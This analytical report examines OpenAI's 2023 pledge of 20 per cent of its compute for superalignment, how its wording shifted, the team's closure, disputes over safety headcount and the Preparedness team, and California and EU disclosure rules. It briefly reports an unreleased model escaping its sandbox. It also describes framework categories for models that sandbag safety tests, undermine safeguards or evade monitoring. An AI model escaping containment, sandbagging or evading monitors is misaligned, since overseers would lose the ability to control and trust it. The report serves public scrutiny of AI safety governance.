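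A fixed amount is not unreasonable, since it could be a very large budget for a new team in its first year, and few companies would commit a fifth of chips they haven't bought yet. But outsiders couldn't convert the percentage into an amount, because OpenAI did not disclose its total computing power for mid-2023. It also did not say whether "secured" meant only chips that were already running or included capacity that suppliers had agreed to deliver later, which could have made the total much larger.

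OpenAI (2023) stated the base date more explicitly in its Bletchley submission, dated 26 October. It told the UK government that it planned to dedicate "20% of the compute we had secured by June 2023" to aligning superintelligence, so the base was fixed. The pledge appeared in a passage about the Superalignment team, and OpenAI described its other new team, Preparedness, separately. In July OpenAI "was dedicating" the compute, but in October it "planned to". This may just be loose drafting, but nearly four months of the four years had passed, and OpenAI did not tell officials how much compute the team had received.

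The timing was even less clear. In a Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 per cent. The pledge might have meant 20 per cent each year for four years, or 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year. The table applies these readings to an invented company whose compute grows tenfold between the first year and the fourth. Each percentage is a share of the company's total compute in that year.

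| Year | Total compute | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Second | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Third | 500 | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Fourth | 1,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| All four | 1,800 | 4.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

OpenAI could say it had kept its promise in every column of the table. On the most generous reading, the research gets 4.4 per cent of the company's compute over the whole period. If OpenAI leaves most of the pledged compute until the end, it can give the research almost none for three years, and nobody can yet accuse it of breaking its promise.

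### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever, a member of OpenAI's board, voted in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, the company rehired Altman, and Sutskever left the board. He never returned to work, according to Kahn, and the rest of the team worked without him until he formally left the company in mid-May 2024. Leike resigned within days.

Leike explained why in a series of posts on X on 17 May. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind". He also wrote, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute", and said that this had made the research harder and harder to do. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team after ten months and moving them to other jobs in the company.

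Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn published an account from about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. OpenAI revised its teams' compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between revisions could request what the company called "flex" compute. The sources said that the Superalignment team's regular budget never came close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that leaders routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. Neither replied to Fortune.

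In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, as a small-scale version of people controlling superintelligence. But one source said the team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after the fight over Altman's job, and that without Sutskever nobody on the team had enough influence to win an argument over chips. Another said the team had struggled to get compute from the start. If the shortage began after November, OpenAI may have meant its July pledge and changed its priorities once Sutskever lost his standing. But if the team was short of compute from the start, OpenAI was already failing to supply it when it described the plan to the UK government in October.

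All of the sources were anonymous, and none gave Fortune a figure for what the team received. They had reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Such agreements make claims about resources harder to check, since hardly anyone outside the company knows how it divides its chips. Leike, who had led the team, complained under his own name. His complaint was milder than Fortune's account but consistent with it.

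The refusals alone did not break the promise as OpenAI had worded it. OpenAI had failed by May 2024 if the promise meant 20 per cent every year, but it still had time if it could leave most of the compute until the fourth year. Closing the team mattered more, because after May 2024 OpenAI could keep its promise only by giving the compute to other teams.

### OpenAI's first replies

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, had already replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that the company's safety work had to rise with "the stakes of each new model". They wanted to put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about how to control future ones. Plenty of people in the field would agree that experiments on existing systems teach more, but that doesn't explain what happened to the compute.

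On the day Fortune published its article, OpenAI (2024) issued a safety update for the AI Seoul Summit. The company had just signed the summit's commitments, including the promise of "sufficient resources" for safety. In the update, OpenAI listed ten safety practices and wrote that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI and our investment will only increase over time". It did not mention the 20 per cent pledge or the Superalignment team, which it had described to the UK seven months earlier and which no longer existed.

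By the end of May, OpenAI had also formed a new safety group led by board members, including Altman, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. Such a group can oversee product decisions, but it does not do the research for which the computing power was pledged.

### The senators' question

In a letter of 22 July 2024, five US senators asked Altman twelve questions about safety, security and the treatment of employees who raise concerns (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). The first was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety".

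The senators' wording was looser than OpenAI's. They cited both the original announcement and Fortune's article, but left out the base date, the four-year period and any mention of superintelligence. They also made it easy for OpenAI to avoid giving a number, because they asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. If the answer was yes, the company was to describe the steps it was taking.

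Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered yes on 31 July, two weeks before the deadline. He wrote that OpenAI had promised AI safety at least a fifth of the computing resources "we had secured", spread over "a multi-year period", and that it continued to uphold this. He said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to a specific team. He did not say how much compute OpenAI had used for safety so far. Within a day, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported the answer as a promise of 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources, omitting that the pledge covered only resources secured by the time it was made, which made it smaller.

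Altman shortened the wording further in a post on 1 August, which Engadget reproduced. He wrote that, "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 per cent of "the computing resources" to safety across the entire company.

The senators would have learned more by asking how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much of it it had since used for aligning superintelligence. Both questions have numerical answers, whether or not the company thinks it is keeping its promise.

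### How the wording changed

| Statement | Use of the compute | Base | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Aligning superintelligence, mainly through the new team | Compute secured by then | Four years |
| Bletchley submission, October 2023 | Aligning superintelligence, in a passage about the team | Compute secured by June 2023 | No period for the compute; four years to solve the problem |
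| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | AI safety across the company | Compute "we had secured" | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | Safety across the entire company | "The computing resources" | None |

Kwon was right that the pledge was never strictly for one team, since OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But the other teams were supposed to contribute to aligning superintelligence, and Kwon replaced that purpose with AI safety in general. The evidence is against his claim that OpenAI had always intended this. In 2023 the company told the public that Superalignment was an addition to its work on current models, and it told the UK government about the 20 per cent only in connection with superintelligence.

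The wider purpose could let a company keep the promise with little or no extra compute. Suppose the invented company, which has 100 units of compute a year and has pledged 20 units over four years, already uses 5 units a year to test its current products and filter out harmful answers. That work adds up to 20 units over four years, so under the new wording the company could keep its promise without using any more compute or doing any research on superintelligence.

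OpenAI could defend the change on its merits. If Altman and Brockman were right that testing today's models is the best way to learn to control later ones, the two kinds of work are hard to separate, and a company might sensibly stop budgeting for them separately. But Kwon told the senators that the commitment had meant this all along, rather than announcing that OpenAI had changed its mind.

The base changed in the opposite direction. Kwon partly kept the original limit with the words "had secured", although a senator would need to know the 2023 text to notice it. Taken literally, Altman's version is a much bigger promise, because 20 per cent of the company's current compute grows as the company does. In the tenfold example, it would be 200 units a year by the end instead of 20. He probably didn't mean that, since he presented it as repeating the July pledge. Both 2024 versions also add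 "at least", which makes the promise sound stronger, though a minimum matters little when the company chooses what to count.

The promise is harder to test without the four-year period. Outsiders could fairly ask for the result when the original period ends in July 2027, but a "multi-year" promise has no end date.

### Evidence on the spending

OpenAI appears never to have published how much compute it has used under the pledge. A useful account would give its total compute as of mid-2023, the amount used each year since, and the projects it counts toward the pledge. The mid-2023 total is now more than three years old and competitors could probably learn little from it, so commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding it than it was in 2023.

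Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. Sutskever testified on 11 May that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He had led the team when OpenAI made the pledge, so he was well placed to say under oath whether the compute arrived, at least until November 2023. WIRED's account of his hour on the stand does not mention the 20 per cent.

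Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, had testified four days earlier that the company had become less focused on research and more on products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She had worked on AGI Readiness, a team that studied the risks of AI as capable as people. When OpenAI dissolved the team at the end of 2024, it let the members look for other jobs at the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her concentrate on the work she wanted to do, and she left.

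The newspaper also reports that OpenAI told Campbell at the end of 2024 that it would disband the Superalignment team. That date is almost certainly wrong, either because she misremembered it or because the newspaper misreported it. Fortune reported the closure when it happened in May 2024, and WIRED gives the same month.

In cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether developing AI took massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer seems to conflict with the Superalignment plan, which depended on large amounts of compute, though she may have been thinking of the race to build bigger models rather than safety research. She did not address how OpenAI divided the compute it had.

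The trial's outcome does not show whether OpenAI delivered the compute, because Musk's claims were about the company's charitable purpose and its turn to profit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

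In August 2026 another figure of 20 per cent appeared, which is easy to confuse with the pledge. After an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, the company said that its new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to its compute costs. This is an addition to the compute used for other work, not a share of the total. If OpenAI uses 20 units on monitoring for every 100 units of the work it monitors, the monitoring takes a sixth of the combined 120. The monitoring is also an ongoing part of operating the models more safely, whereas the 2023 pledge was for research on a problem that OpenAI had not solved.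 Under Altman's 2024 wording, however, OpenAI could count all of the monitoring towards the pledge.

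## OpenAI's safety headcount and the dispute over its Preparedness team

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team on 26 October 2023, the same date as its submission to the UK government. *OpenAI forms new team to assess ‘catastrophic risks’ of AI* (Roth, 2023) described the team's job as mitigating catastrophic risks, including nuclear threats. A former employee and a board member later gave very different figures for the company's safety staff. Then, in August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denied.

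OpenAI's description of the Preparedness team's job became narrower over the team's first 16 months. In December 2023 the company was replacing its trust and safety division, whose head, Dave Willner, had stepped down in July. The Verge's *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) lists three replacements, which are Safety Systems, for the safe release of models; Superalignment, for AI smarter than people; and Preparedness, for safety assessments of OpenAI's large general-purpose models. Superalignment and Preparedness already existed, so at most one of the three was new.

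OpenAI described the team again in February 2025, before a summit in Paris, in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. The company said the team focuses on "identifying, forecasting and quantifying frontier capabilities and potential catastrophic risks", while other teams make the models safer, write the rules for users and enforce them.

A team that measures risk can show that a model would help someone build a weapon, but reducing that risk means changing the model or holding back its release, which takes authority over the people building it. There is a good case for separating the two jobs, because people tend to grade their own safeguards generously. But anyone who remembered the 2023 announcement could reasonably have thought that one team did both.

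Under the rules in force in February 2025, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it scored "high" or lower. Whoever produced the scores therefore had some influence over releases, even without a veto.

### Who makes the decision

Two months later the company rewrote those rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which doesn't mention the Preparedness team. It covers three "Tracked Categories" of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A decision on a new model goes through these steps:

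1. The model takes a set of automated tests, and the results go into a Capabilities Report. OpenAI does not specify who runs the tests or writes the report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It can ask for deeper tests, which may involve human experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reads a second report on the safeguards. It then recommends a release, more testing or stronger protection.
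4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

OpenAI describes the advisory group's mandate much more precisely than most companies describe theirs. It states that its leaders can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The leaders also appoint the group's members to one-year terms and choose its chair. Employees can, within limits, ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, so a decision to ignore a warning would be hard to keep secret within the company.

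Under these rules, the Preparedness team had no formal power to stop a model. It may still have had a lot of informal power, since the advisory group can only judge the evidence it receives.

### Kokotajlo's estimate

The first of the two staffing figures came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. That August, he estimated that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI and that about 16 were left. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.) *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported the estimate and named eight of the people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Those eight, plus the former Superalignment heads Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, account for ten of the about 14 departures the estimate implies, and Kokotajlo may be the eleventh.

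The names make the estimate more believable, but it is still one person's count. Kokotajlo had been gone for four months and probably relied partly on friends who still worked there. It is also hard to say who belonged to the group. After Superalignment closed, some of its researchers moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, and someone else might have counted them differently. OpenAI's spokesperson told Fortune that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". In the published comments, the spokesperson did not dispute the estimate or offer another number.

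Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, the result of "people sort of individually giving up" as the company put more weight on products. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish.

How much this matters depends partly on how seriously one takes the risk. Goldman cites several prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who considered the focus on AI's threat to humanity overhyped and thought AGI was decades away. On their view, OpenAI could lose these specialists without making its products more dangerous. But Goldman also points out that AGI safety researchers had found some of the best ways to control existing models, for instance to stop them from writing malware. Losing those researchers might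 therefore make a company's current products harder to control.

Other outlets soon applied the estimate to the wrong group. Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI's Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* treated the 30 people as the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had already disbanded, and Kokotajlo as a former member. The headline also applied the estimate to the whole safety team, although it covered only long-term researchers and Goldman had made clear that other employees worked on the safety of current models.

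### About 200 people

Zico Kolter gave the second figure in May 2026, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and chairs its Safety and Security Committee. He testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's running coverage of the trial. He listed the groups they belonged to:

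- Safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- Preparedness, which handles the Preparedness Framework
- Alignment, which helps to train models to follow human values
- Model policy, which writes the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave
- Other teams that carry out investigations

Kolter's list is more useful than the total, because it shows how broad his definition of safety was. Kokotajlo's was much narrower.

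| | Kokotajlo | Kolter |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2024 | May 2026 |
| People counted | Those working on the safety of future AGI | Those working on any kind of safety |
| Figure | About 30, falling to about 16 | About 200 |
| Position | Former employee speaking to a journalist | Board member under oath |
| Not given | Who was on the list | The size of each group, and how many worked full time |

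A company's total safety staff can grow while its long-term research group shrinks, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew twelvefold in less than two years, or that Kolter disproved Kokotajlo. Suppose a company has 150 safety staff, 30 of whom study long-term risks. If 14 of those 30 leave and the company hires 50 people to build filters and investigate misuse, its safety staff grows to 186 while its long-term research group falls to 16.

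Kolter came closest to Kokotajlo's subject when he discussed the closure of two teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. He said other teams were doing some of the closed teams' research. This is plausible, but "some" could mean most of the old projects or only a few. Comparing the figures properly would require knowing how many of the 200 worked on risks from future systems.

Kolter testified under oath, which makes his figure stronger evidence than a press release. But he is a director rather than a manager, so he presumably got the headcount from OpenAI's staff. His figure of "about 200" could also include people who spend only part of their time on safety.

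OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). On the March figure, the 200 safety staff made up about 4.4 per cent of the workforce, though the share in May was probably a little lower because the company was hiring quickly. If OpenAI reached 8,000 employees without adding safety staff, the share would fall to 2.5 per cent. Keeping it at 4.4 per cent would take about 155 more safety staff. The planned hires were for product development, engineering, research and sales. Some of the researchers may well work on safety, but the plan as reported did not list safety as a priority.

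The similar figure calculated for Microsoft in 2023, 4.9 per cent, was a share of its AI employees rather than of all its staff.

Two months before the testimony, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner has 300 or 400 seats, so Kolter's 200 would fill at least half of them without counting anyone from Anthropic or Google. Olson was probably using a narrower definition of safety work, closer to Kokotajlo's. Her point about the imbalance holds under either definition, since even 200 people are few compared with the thousands doing everything else.

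### Two requests for a delay

Kolter also testified that his committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". This is rare evidence that a safety body has used its power, and he would have known it first-hand. OpenAI wrote in the February 2025 update that the committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". A request is weaker than an order, though the difference may not matter if management always agrees. The Verge's coverage does not name the models or give the length of any delay, so it is unclear whether the committee got the delays it requested.

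The committee learns about a model mainly through reports from the executives who want to release it. When Fortune (2025) profiled Kolter, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics was "cautiously optimistic" about his role, particularly if the committee "is actually able to hire staff". With its own staff, the committee could check the company's tests itself.

### Four changes in under two years

By the time Kolter testified, OpenAI had closed two more teams whose work related to safety. It made two further changes that summer.

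| Date | Change | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | OpenAI dissolves AGI Readiness | They could look for other jobs in the company |
| By February 2026 | OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment | All seven move to other teams |
| July 2026 | OpenAI puts safety and research under one vice president | The head of safety systems leaves |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI divides the Preparedness work by subject | Nobody appears to lose a job, and the team's head moves to a narrower role |

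Rosie Campbell, who left when AGI Readiness closed, told the court in May 2026 that she had worried about the directors who joined the board after the fight over Sam Altman's job in November 2023. She thought they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Kolter's appointment nine months later partly addressed that concern.

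It is less clear whether Mission Alignment was a safety team. OpenAI created it in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its purpose as promoting the company's mission that AGI should benefit everyone, which sounds like advocacy inside the company. But Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's own description of the team's focus as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which could describe half of the groups on Kolter's list.

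OpenAI gave Achiam the new title of chief futurist. At the trial he described the job as thinking about AI's side effects on society, the economy and security, and called it his "best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI". The company could therefore argue in May that one senior person still worked mainly toward the old team's purpose, but by August he had left too.

The July merger affected far more people. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems, including the preparedness tests, since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. This account comes from *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which is based on a Wired report. Stan also noted that OpenAI had put its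 safety organisation under a research leader once before in the past two years.

A single leader over both safety and research can settle disputes quickly and give safety researchers early access to new models. But if the heads of safety and research report to the same vice president and neither manages the other, they have to take their disagreements to that vice president, who can decide them without the chief executive or the board necessarily hearing about them.

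### The dispute of August 2026

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, the month of the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, and the site later admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. An OpenAI spokesperson then told the site, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

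The newspaper and OpenAI agreed on most of the facts, and both described the work as divided by subject. The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

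OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness. After about five months leading the team, he moved to a different role at OpenAI, studying the implications of AI that improves itself. The spokesperson's statement did not name a new head of Preparedness.

OpenAI had also described the change as streamlining, which fits either account because it can mean simplifying a team or getting rid of it. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* placed the change among a wave of executive departures as the company prepared to go public.

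The three subjects OpenAI listed are the three Tracked Categories in its 2025 framework. This supports the company's case, because each risk with a formal threshold still had someone in charge. But the framework also has five Research Categories, which OpenAI wanted to study before setting thresholds. They include models that deliberately do badly on safety tests and models that undermine the safeguards placed on them. The spokesperson did not say who was responsible for these categories.

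Some dangers also involve several subjects at once. In the framework, OpenAI warned that a model with strong hacking skills that could also act alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring, which could leave OpenAI unable to track all the other risks. A cybersecurity lead would probably notice the hacking skills, but the biology lead would need to know that the monitoring was no longer reliable. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to connect such findings, and Jain could too, but both have many other duties.

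Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the chief executive decided what to do about it. The Next Web argued that a named team used to "own" the decision that a model had become too dangerous, which overstates the team's authority, at least under that framework. It also argued that this responsibility now lay with senior staff inside the product teams. If OpenAI kept the 2025 rules, the change in July affected who gathered the evidence but not who made the final decision.

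The Next Web also made a fair case for the new arrangement, arguing that a central team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on. In early August, soon after the change, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. So someone was still running tests, and management was still willing to act on the results. But it is hard to credit the new structure, because the tests may have begun before the reorganisation and OpenAI did not say who decided to slow the work.

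### What makes a team exist

OpenAI and the Financial Times could both be telling the truth if they meant different things by "team". The word could refer to people who share a leader, a remit, a budget or a name.

A shared leader is a weak test on its own, because any two employees of a company share a boss at some level. The subject leads all report to Jain, who is also responsible for other safety work, whereas Scandinaro's main job had been Preparedness. Unless OpenAI appointed a successor without announcing it, the group lost the only senior person who worked mainly on catastrophic risk as a whole.

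Most of the Preparedness team's remit survived, since people kept testing for the three main dangers. The search for dangers outside the existing list is the part most likely to have ended. In the February 2025 update, OpenAI had included "unknown unknowns" among the risks its framework covered. A biology lead has little reason to look for new risks that don't involve biology, so someone needs to be specifically responsible for this search.

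Outsiders know nothing about the budget, though it may matter most in practice. Subject leads with their own staff and computing power can finish a slow test even when the engineers around them are hurrying to launch, but if they have to borrow people from the teams they work in, they can lose those people to a product deadline. The framework makes the company's leaders responsible for providing the resources but does not set an amount.

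Keeping a team's name takes almost no effort, but it can still be useful because journalists and former employees can ask what happened to a named team, as they did here.

On this evidence, the Financial Times was probably right that Preparedness had stopped being a separate team with its own head, and OpenAI was right that most of the work continued. OpenAI could make its denial much more convincing, without helping an attacker, by publishing who leads Preparedness, how many people work on it full time and who now writes the Capabilities Reports.

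The dispute also shows that a total headcount would have revealed little about the change to Preparedness. In May, less than three months before the change, Kolter had listed Preparedness as one of OpenAI's safety groups. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so he could have given the same figure of about 200 in August.

### David Robinson's resignation

By early October 2026, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

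Robinson's job makes the criticism more serious than a complaint from someone in an unrelated department. Whoever leads the writing of a safety report collects results from many teams and decides how to describe them to the public, and so is likely to hear about problems that never appear in print. The reports could still be accurate even if the culture was broken, because careful authors can write accurate reports at a company whose priorities they have come to distrust.

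The August slowdown supports the second half of OpenAI's reply, but the reply does not address Robinson's complaint about culture. A company can delay a dangerous model and still make its safety staff feel that their warnings are unwelcome. OpenAI could ask Robinson's former colleagues in an anonymous survey whether that was true there, and publish the results.

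## What laws and securities filings now make companies say

California and the European Union now make the largest AI companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks, and US securities law makes companies that sell shares to the public disclose what matters to investors. None of these rules requires a company to publish how many people work on safety, so OpenAI could leave the size and leadership of its Preparedness group unclear in August 2026 without breaking a staffing rule. A company can be fined or sued over what it writes in the documents these rules require, so those documents are still worth comparing with the voluntary reports.

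### California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In the act's findings, the California Legislature argued that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust (*California SB 53*, 2025). The main duties fall on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

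Each of these companies must publish a frontier safety framework on its website and follow it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists topics that the framework must cover, including security and the response to serious incidents. The topic closest to staffing is how the company institutes "internal governance practices" to make sure it carries out the rest of the framework. A company could address this by listing officers and what each has the authority to stop, or by writing a paragraph that says its governance is suitable.

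The Act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks either. Neither rule applies to statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

Whether the Act's ban covers a headcount claim depends on what the people do. If a company announced that 200 people test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, when only 20 do, that would be a false statement about managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The ban probably wouldn't cover a false count of people working on fairness and privacy. It probably wouldn't have covered Meta's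 2023 sentence about investing in its Responsible AI team either, had the law existed then. It probably does cover OpenAI's denial that it had disbanded Preparedness, though the company could argue that its use of the word "team" was reasonable.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. That is very little for these companies. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, based on the $16.286 billion in revenue reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). A public finding that a company had misled people about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine.

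If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. DLA Piper points out that the law doesn't define the term. A company that names a safety team in its framework and later dissolves it may have to explain why in public, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the description of staff general.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and developers report critical safety incidents to it. The law firm ZwillGen explains that companies can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Readers can see that redacted information is missing, but nothing in the document marks the absence of a staff figure that the company was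 never asked for.

The most direct reference to safety staff is in the Act's whistleblower rules, which protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. To apply the rules, a company has to know roughly which of its employees fit the description. Companies could therefore publish comparable counts based on this legal definition instead of their own, though the Act doesn't require them to.

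Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found that it aligned with them only partly or vaguely. The result depends on the principles chosen, but it is consistent with the staffing provisions, which name a topic and leave the detail to the company.

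### The EU Code of Practice and the Hiroshima questionnaire

The European rules call for more information about resources. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with those duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the chairs who led its drafting. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the safety chapter.

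Companies that sign the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) must assign clear responsibility for managing risks and give the people in charge appropriate resources, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The chapter divides responsibility into oversight, day-to-day ownership of a risk, support and monitoring, and assurance, which means checking that the other three work. The resources include people, money, access to information and computing power. Most of the claims companies have made voluntarily since 2019 about headcount, mandates and resources cover these same subjects.

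The Code sets no minimum for any of them, because what is appropriate depends on the risk. A company with 20 safety researchers and a company with 500 could both say they comply. To dispute the first company's claim, the Commission would have to show that 20 people could not do the work, and it would probably need the company's own records to do that.

The chapter also calls for companies to promote a healthy risk culture. One suggested sign is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns about risks.

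Officials at the EU's AI Office receive the full framework and a report on each model. The public gets summaries only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore give the AI Office exact numbers for its safety staff and budget and leave them out of the version on its website. The fines are also much larger than California's, at up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $35 billion, roughly Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, the maximum would be about $1 billion.

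The Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7, carries no fines. Its questions cover how a company has built risk management into its governance, whether it trains the relevant staff, and how it advances safety research, but not headcounts or budgets. Every answer is public, so a company can't use the framework to tell a regulator anything it wants to keep from competitors.

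| Rules | What they ask about staff | Public | Officials only |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Act | Internal governance practices | Framework and a report on each model, with redactions | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports |
| EU Code | Who is responsible, and whether they have enough people, money and computing power | Summaries, where necessary | Full framework and model reports |
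| Hiroshima questionnaire | Governance and staff training | All answers | Nothing |
| US securities law | Total employees, and other workforce measures that matter to investors | The whole prospectus | Drafts, for a time |

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. It serves as the company's framework under the California law and as the public summary of the fuller framework that the EU Code requires. It doesn't replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

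OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes risks in much more detail than it describes people. It sets out three tiers of danger for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. In the top cyber tier, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

| Role or body | Stated power |
|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends whether OpenAI can justify a model's risks; can propose changes to the framework |
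| Heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness; chief information security officer; chief compliance officer; general counsel; executive leadership | Can propose changes to the framework |
| Legal department | Runs the process for changes and decides which ones are required |
| Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Receives important changes "for oversight" |
| Board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | Oversees systemic risk for EU purposes; receives important changes |
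| Incident response teams | Investigate and contain incidents |

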